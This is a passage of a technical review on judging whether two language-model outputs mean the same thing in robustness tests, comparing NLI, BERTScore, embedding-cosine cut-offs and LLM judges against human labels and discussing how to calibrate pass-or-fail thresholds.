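The drawback of using NLI is a weaker match with human ratings. NLI metrics were also close to guessing on errors in writing quality. That may be a problem for grading translations, but it matters less here because a robustness test should usually ignore a typo in the output if the meaning is clear. In summarization, the NLI metrics kept their advantage on the error tests and were roughly as good as the older metrics on standard benchmarks.

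Chen and Eger recommend averaging NLI-based and similarity-based metrics. In translation, giving NLI a weight of 0.2 and BERTScore 0.8 raised accuracy on the error tests by about 24% and correlation with human ratings by about 4%. However, a weighted average is risky as a pass-or-fail rule. An answer with a similarity of 0.98 and an entailment score of 0 has a weighted average of 0.78, which would pass a cut-off of 0.75. Requiring a passing score on each metric would avoid this.

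The test only ranks two candidates, so it doesn't supply a cut-off. Many of the errors were also crude, such as replacing "Mali" with "Melissa". Chen and Eger acknowledge that subtler changes would probably be harder to detect.

### Long answers

Most NLI datasets consist of short sentences, and the published checks on semantic entropy also used short text. The answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main experiments averaged 96 characters, shorter than many single sentences in a chatbot's reply.

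Limits on input length can make the problem worse. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) caps each pair of answers at 100 tokens in some of its experiments and cuts the longer answer first. That is reasonable for brief factual answers, but if two answers have 80 tokens each, the NLI model receives only about 50 from each. Programs normally cut from the end, so they could remove a warning in the last sentence before the comparison starts. The test would then produce a false pass with no sign that anything was missing.

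Splitting the text into sentences doesn't always improve accuracy. Chen and Eger tested SummaC, which compares texts sentence by sentence and combines the scores. It chose correctly in 53% of their error tests on summaries, compared with 72% for the same NLI model applied to the whole text.

Farquhar and colleagues split texts into claims instead. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times, which made 18 new answers per claim and 2,700 in total. The team then compared the new answers with the claim and averaged the entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The team agreed with all the splits into claims but found that badly targeted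 questions were the main source of error.

A robustness test could use a simpler version, since it already has two texts to compare. The tester would split both answers into claims, then check each claim against the whole of the other answer. But errors add up over many checks. Suppose two equivalent answers contain ten claims each, and the scorer recognizes a supported claim 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 checks succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the test would raise a false alarm on almost two thirds of equivalent pairs. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, each check would have to be right 99.7% of the time.

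The tester could accept a pair if, say, 90% of the checks succeed. But then an answer could lose one claim in ten and still pass, and the lost claim could be the safety warning. Marking some claims as essential in advance would help, though someone who knows the subject would have to do it.

### Replacing the NLI model

A large language model can judge equivalence instead. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their sentence-length answers because its predictions agreed well with human raters. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) tested two Qwen models on the related task of grading how consistent five answers were in meaning. On 100 sets of answers, the models gave the same grade as two experts 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. The paper calls the models' grades a robust proxy for human judgement. That may be fair for averages, but a pass-or-fail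 test depends on individual decisions, and about a third of the grades differed from the experts'.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), Hoche, Guimard and Franchi propose a replacement that takes less compute. They found that NLI models did badly on pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of ...", which scored only 0.29 on average. A general sentence encoder had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs with the key fact changed.

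Their solution is an encoder that embeds a question together with one answer. To train it, they sampled many answers to each question and had a language model mark them as right or wrong. Training pulled the embeddings of right answers together and pushed those of wrong answers away from them. Two answers match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.5.

Replacing the NLI model with this encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 and made the comparisons about 30 times faster. However, the training assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. This assumption suits questions with one short answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" For advice about a cleaning product, answers with and without a warning about bleach could both count as correct, and the encoder would learn to treat them as equivalent.

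## Four scorers compared with human judgement on TruthfulQA

Chen and Eger compared entailment with BERTScore on translations. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) came closer to a robustness test in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. They compared these and other scorers with human labels on answers to reworded questions.

### From exact match to an agreement function

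Their measure extends an earlier one for single words. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave models two versions of a sentence with a blank at the end, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", and checked whether each model filled both blanks with the same word. The larger BERT model did so for 61.1% of pairs. The models chose from a fixed list of names, so comparing strings was enough to tell whether two answers matched.

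For free text, Raj and colleagues replaced the string comparison with an agreement function *f*, which takes two answers and returns a number from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). For *n* answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

Consistency = (1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × the sum of *f*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) over all ordered pairs with *i* ≠ *j*.

If *f* is 1 for identical strings and 0 for all others, this is the formula that Elazar and colleagues used.

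Suppose a generator receives three versions of the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" and gives these answers:

- A: "Nothing happens."
- B: "Nothing happens, because the seeds are harmless."
- C: "A watermelon grows in your stomach."

Three answers make six ordered pairs, and the consistency score depends on which function compares them.

| Agreement function | Ordered pairs that agree | Consistency |
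|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None | 0/6 = 0 |
| Two-way entailment | None | 0/6 = 0 |
| One-way entailment | B entails A | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| A person who thinks A and B give the same answer | A with B, B with A | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The formula counts each pair in both directions, so one-way entailment earns half the credit of full agreement.

Averaging over all pairs also means that no answer has to serve as the original. In the earlier example about taking a tablet with food or milk, the result depended on which answer came from the unperturbed prompt. With the same scores and cut-off, the pairwise formula gives 4/6, or 0.67, whichever answer that is.

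However, one minus this score differs from the failure rate of a test that compares each answer with the original. If four of five answers agree and one differs, 8 of the 20 ordered pairs disagree and the consistency is 0.6. Comparing the other four answers with the original gives a failure rate of 25%, or 100% if the original is the one that differs. A failure-rate limit set for one method therefore can't be used for the other.

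### The questions and the human labels

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Raj and colleagues used three paraphrasing methods to produce 8,956 rewordings, then filtered these to 3,962, or just under five per question. They tested four of Meta's OPT models on these, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They also tested the much larger GPT-3, but only on a sample of 100 questions.

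Three volunteers then labelled 903 pairs of answers, drawn from 100 questions, as consistent or inconsistent. Their Fleiss kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84. For example, if they would have agreed on half the pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.84 would mean they agreed on 92%. This suggests that people can make this judgement reliably, at least for answers like these.

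The table shows the Spearman correlation between each scorer's consistency values and the human labels. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column comes from a follow-up paper, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which used text-davinci-003, a newer version of GPT-3.

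| Scorer | OPT-2.7B, 2022 | text-davinci-003, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of groups with the same meaning | Not tested | 0.83 |
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | Not tested |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Shared names | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The paraphrase detector is a DeBERTa model trained on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with swapped words. For entailment, the 2022 paper lists a very large DeBERTa model in its main text but the much smaller base version in its appendix, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

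Entailment correlated more strongly with human judgement than BERTScore and the detector did, and all three did better than word overlap. The sizes of these gaps are less certain. If each correlation covers the 100 labelled questions, a rough 95% interval is 0.58 to 0.79 for entailment and 0.38 to 0.67 for BERTScore. The difference between BERTScore and the detector is too small to show which is better.

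All these models are old, and the 2022 correlations come from only one of them, a small model that always output its most probable next token. Reassuringly, the follow-up study found almost the same values for entailment and the detector on a far more capable model, and the study's human labellers agreed with a kappa of 0.9. But both studies used TruthfulQA and shared several authors, so this is only a partial replication.

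The correlation of 0.83 for entropy presumably omits a minus sign, since low entropy means high agreement. The entropy method also differed from the other scorers because it first reduced each answer to a few words, then used another language model, Flan-T5-XL, to compare the short answers with the question in view. Those steps, rather than the entropy formula, may explain its closer match with human judgement.

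The follow-up also compared rewording with random variation. The detector accepted 82.1% of answer pairs when text-davinci-003 answered the original question at different temperatures, but 53.9% when the question was reworded. Most of the disagreement after rewording therefore can't be explained by random sampling.

### A test with more people and newer models

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, asked 2,976 people to rate the similarity of pairs of answers on a six-point scale. Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models generated the answers, ten for each of 100 unchanged prompts. BERTScore correlated with the ratings at 0.71, much higher than the 0.54 on TruthfulQA, but ROUGE, which measures word overlap, reached 0.73.

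This result doesn't mean that counting words is a good test of equivalence. Repeated answers to one prompt often share their wording, and only 2,938 of the 4,500 pairs were unique. Any scorer gives identical answers the maximum score, which probably raised every correlation. People also rated degrees of similarity, whereas the TruthfulQA labellers decided whether two answers were equivalent.

BERTScore's correlation with human judgement also depended on the type of prompt. It was between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the model, for questions about a short story, but only 0.57 to 0.60 for real prompts that people had sent to chatbots. A scorer's agreement with people on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere, so a tester should label some answers from the system under test.

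### BERTScore's narrow range

Across the five models in the 2022 study, with and without random sampling, average consistency ranged from 85.6% to 92.3% when measured by BERTScore and from 4.4% to 42.5% when measured by entailment. The OPT model with 350 million parameters, using random sampling, scored lowest on both measures. Its answers averaged 85.6% on BERTScore even though hardly any of them entailed each other.

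Rescaling is meant to widen this narrow band. With a hypothetical baseline of 0.85, it would turn 0.856 into 0.04 and 0.923 into 0.49, a range about as wide as that of the entailment scores.

In Raj and colleagues' own figures, BERTScore and entailment rank the ten combinations of model and sampling method in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between the two scorers' averages. Calling BERTScore "relatively uninformative" for comparing models of different sizes, as they do, is therefore too harsh. BERTScore's narrow range is mainly a problem when setting a cut-off. The least and most consistent systems are less than seven points apart, so moving the cut-off by one or two points could change the result a great deal.

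### One detector for both questions and answers

The 2022 study used the paraphrase detector twice, first to help select rewordings that kept the question's meaning and later to test whether the answers meant the same thing. The cut-off was a probability of 0.8 both times.

This is circular, because the same error in the detector affects both decisions. Suppose it can't distinguish "before" from "after". It might then accept "What should I eat after a race?" as a paraphrase of "What should I eat before a race?" If the generator replies "Eat a banana after the race" and "Eat a banana before the race", the detector would accept these as equivalent too. The test would record a success, although both the questions and the answers differ in meaning.

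A detector that is too strict rejects unusual but correct rewordings of a question, so the generator is tested only on the easy ones.

Raj and colleagues reduced the risk by ranking the rewordings by the detector's probability, keeping the top six for each question and then having people remove those they considered wrong. Although this last step should have made the questions more consistent, the detector's score for their consistency fell slightly, from 93.34% to 92.42%. The high score was therefore poor evidence that the questions were equivalent.

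The practical damage seems small in this case. The detector's consistency score for OPT-2.7B was 35.0% without the human filtering and 37.6% with it. The human labels also provide a check on the answers that doesn't depend on the detector.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* avoids the problem by checking questions and answers in different ways. A language model produced ten rewordings of each of 200 medical exam questions. A rewording passed if at least two of three NLI models gave entailment a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions, and 1,776 of the 2,000 did. Two language-model judges rejected 23 of these. A clinician reviewed all 1,776 without seeing the judges' decisions, and this review restored eight of the 23, leaving 1,761.

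The answers were multiple-choice letters, so comparing them needed no scorer. An error in the NLI models could let a bad rewording through the filter, but it couldn't hide a changed answer. This makes the design much cleaner, though it doesn't validate NLI as a scorer of free-text answers. The clinician didn't review the 224 rewordings that failed the filter.

### Answers that agree and are all wrong

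Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact. It was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

Raj and colleagues found no positive link between consistency and accuracy in OPT-2.7B. The human consistency labels correlated at −0.10 with each of two accuracy measures. But both measures only compare an answer's wording with reference answers, and they correlated at just 0.48 with each other, so poor measurement of accuracy may partly explain the lack of a positive link. TruthfulQA is also built around misconceptions, where one would most expect a model to repeat the same false answer.

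Other evidence connects accuracy and consistency. Elazar and colleagues found that the larger BERT model's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right with at least one wording and 48.1% on facts it never got right. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), training RoBERTa models on more text raised accuracy and consistency together.

These results are compatible because better training can improve both consistency and accuracy across a series of models, even if one model's most consistent answers are no more likely to be true than its others. High accuracy also guarantees high consistency when a question has one correct answer. If nine of ten replies give that answer, at least 72 of the 90 ordered pairs agree, so consistency is at least 0.8. The reverse doesn't hold, because ten identical wrong replies have a consistency of 1.

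Improving either consistency or accuracy can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. In a 2023 follow-up, Raj and colleagues tested a method that shows a model several of its earlier answers and asks it to choose one. For text-davinci-003, this raised consistency by the entailment measure from 35.5% to 84.4%, while accuracy by word overlap fell from 42.1% to 41.0%. For StableVicuna-13B, consistency fell from 24.9% to 10.3%, while the other accuracy measure, BLEURT, rose from 43.1% to 63.4%.

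On one of the clinical study's two question sets, a biomedical version of Qwen3 had the highest accuracy of 16 models, at 72%. It was also the least stable by one measure, since for 37% of questions at least one rewording changed whether its answer was correct. A small Qwen2.5 model tied for the lowest accuracy, at 29%, but was the most stable, at 15%. A model with low accuracy has few correct answers that rewording could make wrong, so choosing on stability alone would favour the less accurate model here.

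### Answers that differ and are both acceptable

Consistency scores can also penalize a generator for giving different correct answers. If someone asks for a country that borders Greece, "Albania" and "Bulgaria" are both correct, but neither entails the other, so an entailment scorer would count a failure. Elazar and colleagues excluded questions of this kind from their consistency measure for that reason.

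Many free-text requests, such as those for a birthday message or a dinner recipe, have good answers that differ in meaning. Even the most accurate scorer would mark two such answers as not equivalent, so a better scorer can't stop good answers from failing the robustness test.

A robustness test could count only contradictions as failures. It would then accept two answers that name different neighbours of Greece, provided the scorer correctly labelled the pair as neutral. Like the lenient entailment rule, though, it would miss an answer that dropped a safety warning. In the 2022 study, contradiction had a correlation of only −0.28 with the human labels, but the labellers had judged equivalence, so this figure doesn't measure how well the scorer found contradictions.

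The safer approach is to decide before the test which prompts need the same answer every time, such as those asking for a dose, a deadline or a legal limit. For other prompts, the tester could check each answer separately against a list of requirements, for example that a recipe contains no nuts.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Different scorers give very different numbers for the same system, but they may still agree on which system is better. In November 2026, Paul, Zhu and Bayley tested this with ten measures of text similarity and distance in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*. They replaced words in 900 descriptions of Java programming tasks with words of similar meaning. Starting with the version closest to the original, they looked for the first one that made the model write a program that behaved differently. Changing two or three words was usually enough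 to change the program's behaviour.

The study used the similarity measures to compare the task descriptions, which are inputs, and compared the outputs by running the programs. It therefore doesn't directly test scorers of free-text answers.

For Gemini Pro 1.0, the first failure came at an average similarity of 0.93 by cosine, 0.70 by ROUGE-L and 0.43 by BLEU, another measure of shared word sequences. Despite these different values, Gemini Pro and Codex ranked ahead of Llama 2 and Falcon on all ten measures.

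Paul and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent across all the measures, which is true only of those two groups. Codex ranked first on BLEU, and Gemini Pro ranked first on the other nine measures. Llama 2 ranked ahead of Falcon on two measures and behind it on eight. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant, and two measures couldn't reliably separate any of the models. All four models are also years old.

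Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) provide a closer parallel in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* because they scored the outputs. They reworded prompts for ten tasks and used three sentence encoders to measure the cosine distance between the answers. The encoders gave somewhat different distances but ranked the models in the same order. All three encoders belong to the same family, however, so they may share weaknesses. Differences between models of similar size and training were often not significant.

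The average distance for GPT-3.5, the most stable model in that study, was 0.42, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.58. A typical pair of its answers would therefore fall below the cut-off of 0.8 that Cho and colleagues used. The answers in this study could differ in tone, emphasis and content, and the encoders respond to all three.

These results support using a scorer to compare systems, or to check whether an update has made a system less stable, provided the difference is large and the scorer, prompts and settings stay the same. A second scorer of a different type would make the comparison more convincing.

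The results don't support a single pass mark for all scorers. In the 2022 study, GPT-3 without random sampling was the most consistent model by every measure. It scored 92.3% with BERTScore, 62.2% with the paraphrase detector, 42.5% with entailment and 30.4% with word overlap. If a contract required a text generator to be "at least 80% consistent" and didn't name a scorer, the supplier could pass by choosing BERTScore.

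## An audit of fixed similarity cut-offs

Many programs already decide whether two texts mean the same thing by applying a fixed cut-off to a similarity score, often the cosine similarity of two whole-text embeddings. Cho and colleagues used this measure in their robustness tests. Frias (2026) audited several of these cut-offs in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* and found a deployed check that accepted all 56 changes of meaning in its test texts.

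### From text to cosine

A model called an encoder produces whole-text embeddings, usually by computing a contextual embedding for each token and combining these into one, for example by averaging them. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers per text, none of which has a readable meaning on its own.

For two embeddings *a* and *b* with *d* numbers each,

cosine = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *a*ᵈ*b*ᵈ) / (length of *a* × length of *b*),

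where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Take *a* = (2, 1, 2) and *b* = (2, 2, 1). The products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both lengths are 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89. Doubling every number in *b* would leave the cosine unchanged, because only the direction counts. Many programs scale each embedding to length 1 in advance, and the cosine is then just the sum of the products.

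Some programs use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so flagging distances above 0.4 is the same as flagging cosines below 0.6.

With BERTScore, a tester can work out on paper how much one changed word lowers the score. A whole-text encoder combines all the words before the comparison, so the tester has to run the encoder on examples to measure the effect.

### Cut-offs already in use

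Frias examined four components. LlamaIndex and LangChain are software libraries for building applications on language models. A drift guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. A semantic cache stores answers to earlier questions and reuses one when a new question is similar enough.

| Component | Cosine cut-off | What the program decides |
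|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a deployed system | 0.60 | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? |
| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | Is this answer correct? |
| Semantic cache | 0.80 | Can the program reuse this stored answer? |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | Is this document redundant? |

A keyword search of other software found 36 places that might contain a fixed similarity cut-off. Frias read the code at 11 of them, and nine compared a cosine similarity with a fixed number. These cut-offs ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The practice therefore exists, but a sample of 11 can't show how common it is.

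### Why reversals score high

Suppose the original instruction is "Take the tablet before meals." Changing one word gives "Take the tablet after meals", which reverses the meaning. "Swallow it prior to eating" keeps the meaning but has no words in common with the original.

Jaccard overlap measures this difference by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The reversal and the original share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67, while the faithful version has an overlap of 0 with the original. In Frias's texts, overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for complete rewrites.

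Wording is therefore a confounder, because it varies along with meaning and distorts any attempt to measure it. A tester who writes examples naturally will compare reversals that keep most of the original wording with paraphrases that keep little of it. Frias simulated this test on two tasks with nine configurations of seven encoders, for 18 combinations. The AUROC never exceeded 0.04, and in 13 combinations it was exactly 0, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase.

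The test measured only how many words changed, so these results don't show that the cosine can detect reversals, even though swapping its classifications would have identified them almost perfectly here.

Frias at first drew the wrong conclusion from the same kind of comparison. Reversing a text moved its embedding less than restating it did in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3, and this was a headline claim of the study for a time. But when the amount of shared wording was equal, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

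### Separating wording from meaning

To separate the two effects, Frias used a two-by-two design. Each original text has four variants, which cover every combination of same or opposite meaning with close or distant wording. For "Take the tablet before meals", a set could look like this:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Take the pill before meals. | Swallow it prior to eating. |
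| Opposite instruction | Take the tablet after meals. | Swallow it once you have eaten. |

Both texts in the "close" column have an overlap of 0.67 with the original, and both in the "distant" column have an overlap of 0. If a scorer gives the upper text a higher score than the lower one in the same column, the amount of shared wording can't be the reason.

Frias made such sets for 10 originals in each of two tasks, 80 pairs in all. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses were the same and whether a rewritten instruction kept its constraint. Frias balanced the overlap without running any encoder, so the scores couldn't influence the choice of texts.

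The cosine separated the columns, which differ in wording, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1 in all nine configurations. It separated the rows within each column, which differ in meaning, less well, with AUROCs from 0.440 to 0.815 and a median of about 0.73. This comparison is a little unfair because the two columns differed greatly in overlap. When the differences in wording were smaller, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

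When a reversal and a paraphrase both had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The deployed drift guard's encoder did about as well as guessing, scoring 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

Even a good encoder needs a suitable cut-off, and here the best cut-off depended on the wording. It shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 on the cosine scale between the close and distant columns. The score alone doesn't show which column a pair belongs to. Using one compromise cut-off for both columns lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15.

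Frias also tried five cut-offs from real software (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) with every configuration and task. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700 across the 90 combinations, with a median of 0.525, barely better than guessing.

### The deployed check

The drift guard had a cut-off of 0.60, but the lowest score of any changed instruction was 0.832, so the guard caught none of the 56 changes. One change turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the pair scored 0.9608. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so its balanced accuracy was 50%.

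Raising the cut-off wouldn't have helped much. Even when Frias tuned it on the test texts, balanced accuracy didn't rise above 0.58. The guard's scores were worst at detecting weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", and changed quantities, with an AUROC below 0.2 for each. These texts had the natural pattern of wording, so the low values partly reflect the confounder, but the same pattern would occur in deployment.

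The library components also did badly on Frias's texts. LlamaIndex's evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder, and its balanced accuracy was only 51% to 59%. LangChain's filter discarded between 20% and 90% of the documents that disagreed with the original, treating them as redundant. None of the four test suites that Frias inspected contained a pair with similar wording and opposite meaning, so the developers' tests couldn't have revealed the problem.

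### Repairs that failed on new texts

Frias then tested three repairs on two collections of instructions. A language model wrote the second collection in a separate session, without seeing the earlier texts or the code. The NLI row shows AUROC, and the other two presumably show balanced accuracy.

| Repair | Earlier texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a stronger encoder, mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
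| Combine cosine with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The combined rule was the most promising repair for an embedding check because it accounts for the confounder. In the earlier collection, faithful rewrites had a word overlap of 0.11 to 0.50, while changed instructions averaged about 0.65, so overlap helped to separate them. In the new collection, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and it no longer helped to separate them from changed instructions. A team that tested the rule only on the earlier texts would probably have thought it worked.

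The result for the NLI model is uncertain, since it comes from 30 changed and 10 faithful instructions and its 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71. NLI metrics did far better in Chen and Eger's tests. Part of the difference may be that NLI datasets consist mostly of statements, while Frias's texts are short instructions. A tester can't assume that a published accuracy will carry over to new material, though this result doesn't show that entailment is useless.

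### How strong the evidence is

The study has one author and covers one deployed system. Each cell of the two-by-two design has only 10 pairs per task, and one annotator labelled them all. A single language model generated the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions. The AUROC values are therefore imprecise. The highest, 0.90, has an interval of 0.73 to 1.

The drift guard's failure is more certain. Every changed instruction scored at least 0.23 above the cut-off, so small errors in the labels or scores wouldn't alter the result. This shows that the cut-off was useless for instructions like these, but it doesn't show that every embedding check would be.

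Research on semantic caches, which uses far more data, shows that the problem isn't limited to Frias's texts. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 requests and found that a loose fixed cut-off gave a wrong answer to between 11% and 34% of them. In their example, a customer asks how to pause a subscription and gets the stored answer about cancelling one. A human check found that errors in the benchmark labels had inflated these rates, and the cache compares questions rather than answers.

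### Why embedding distance can still track meaning

Other research has found that embedding distance agrees well with judged meaning. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used embedding distance to study long conversations between language models in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They embedded everything the models wrote in each block of ten rounds, which gave 1,500 excerpts. They divided all pairs of excerpts into five equal groups by cosine distance and drew 40 pairs from each.

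Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how similar in meaning the two texts in each of the 200 pairs were, using a five-point scale and without seeing the distances. The Spearman correlation between distance and rating was −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5, negative because a larger distance means less similarity. The judges weren't people, but the two gave the same rating 68% of the time and seldom contradicted themselves when they saw a pair again in reverse order.

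These results are compatible with Frias's because the pairs are so different. Kong and colleagues deliberately sampled the whole range of distances, from excerpts with little in common to nearly identical ones. A high correlation over such a range is weak evidence of how well a scorer does in any one part of it. A scorer that put every pair in the right fifth of the range but ordered the pairs within each fifth at random would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.96.

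Two answers to the same question usually share a topic and much of their wording, so most pairs in a robustness test will be similar, and a scorer has to distinguish "withhold" from "administer" within those pairs. The judges could also give their top rating to excerpts that differed in minor details, so a long excerpt with one reversed instruction might still have received it. Embedding distance seems a reasonable way to measure whether a conversation has changed subject, but that doesn't make it a reliable test of whether two instructions are equivalent.

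### Setting a cut-off

A tester should begin by deciding whether two different but equally correct answers, such as two neighbours of Greece, count as a match.

The next step is to collect pairs of outputs with the same generator, subject matter and perturbations as the real test. At least two people should label them without seeing the scores. Labelling them this way matters most near the cut-off. In Xin and Abouelseoud's human check, the benchmark labels were noisy among highly similar pairs, which are the pairs a cut-off has to separate.

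A random sample of outputs shows what error rates to expect in use. Matched sets like Frias's test whether the scorer responds to meaning or wording. A tester needs both but should keep them apart, because adding many artificial reversals to the random sample would distort the error rates.

No cut-off removes both false acceptances and false rejections. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small Qwen model to judge whether paraphrases kept the original meaning. They tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting ratings of 4 or more as equivalent. The model wrongly accepted 108 of the 1,041 non-equivalent pairs and wrongly rejected 145 of the 338 equivalent ones. When they accepted a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.98, false acceptances fell to 2, but false rejections rose to 316.

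The human ratings also needed a cut-off. Of the pairs that the judge accepted, 64% counted as equivalent with a cut-off of 4. Lowering the cut-off to 3.5 would raise this to 81% without any change to the judge.

To choose between cut-offs, the tester has to compare the harm from a false pass with the harm from a false alarm. The numbers in this example are invented. People have labelled 50 pairs of answers as changed in meaning and 50 as equivalent, and the tester expects 10% of pairs in the real test to have changed meaning. The last two columns show the expected errors per 1,000 pairs.

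| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20/50 = 40% | 2/50 = 4% | 60 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 35/50 = 70% | 10/50 = 20% | 30 | 180 |
| 0.95 | 45/50 = 90% | 25/50 = 50% | 10 | 450 |

If both errors count equally, 0.80 is best because it produces the fewest in total. If a false pass counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, the weighted totals are 636 at 0.80, 480 at 0.90 and 550 at 0.95, so 0.90 is best. If it counts 20 times as much, the totals are 1,236, 780 and 650, so 0.95 is best. Balanced accuracy favours 0.90 in every case because it ignores these weights.

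The best cut-off also depends on how often meaning changes. If it changed in only 1% of pairs, 0.80 would be best even with a false pass counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because almost every alarm at the higher cut-offs would be false.

The tester should then fix the cut-off and try it on pairs that other people wrote or collected. If 0.95 catches only 30 of 50 changed pairs in this second set, the expected number of false passes per 1,000 pairs rises from 10 to 40. Chance also leaves a lot of uncertainty, since a detection rate of 45 out of 50 has a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. A tester who knows the error rates can also correct the measured failure rate for them.

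A cut-off needs recalibrating when the scorer or domain changes, because an encoder update can shift every score and a change of subject can alter the wording and the share of changed pairs. Xin and Abouelseoud trained a small model to check uncertain cache matches, using labels from each dataset. This raised its AUROC on new examples from 0.72 to 0.88 for chat prompts and from 0.60 to 0.71 for search queries. On several years of customer-support messages, however, the share of correct matches drifted and the same training made results worse. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the drift, but it works only if someone keeps labelling new pairs.

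### Cut-offs with an error bound

Conformal calibration sets a cut-off with a mathematical limit on one kind of error. A tester could use it, for example, to catch at least 95% of changed pairs.

1. Collect 99 pairs whose meaning has changed.
2. Score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Take the fifth-highest score and flag every new pair that scores no higher.

A new changed pair is missed only if it would rank among the top five of the 100. If it comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely and the chance of a miss is at most 5%. In general, with *n* changed pairs and an allowed miss rate α, the tester sets the cut-off at the score in position (*n* + 1) × α from the top.

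*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used this method to detect answers that a source document didn't support. Its formula rounds fractional positions up, which can put the miss rate very slightly over the limit, but rounding down avoids this.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration pairs and the new pair is equally likely. A different domain or a generator that changes over time breaks this assumption. The limit also applies to an average over all changed pairs, so a scorer could catch every omission, miss every "must" that became "should", and still meet it.

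A weak scorer can have a valid bound and still not be useful. Sinha aimed to detect 95% of unsupported answers with a mixture of embedding, token and NLI scores. When the unsupported answers were correct answers to other questions, the false-alarm rate was 0%. With realistic errors by ChatGPT, the method still caught 94.5% of them, but it also flagged every supported answer. The embedding and NLI scores each had a false-alarm rate of 100% when used alone. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, had a false-alarm rate of 7% but caught only 67% of the errors.

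Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, describe a related method that limits the average error over all pairs, and they also propose it for deciding when two answers match. If *E* is the share of *n* labelled pairs that a cut-off gets wrong, the tester chooses the least strict cut-off for which

(*n* × *E* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

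With 99 pairs and a limit of 5%, the cut-off may produce at most four errors. With fewer than 19 pairs, even a cut-off that produces no errors doesn't qualify. If the errors are false passes, measuring them as a share of all pairs can make the limit almost meaningless. When only 4% of pairs have changed meaning, a scorer that accepts every pair has a false pass on 4% of all pairs, so it meets the 5% limit without detecting any changes.

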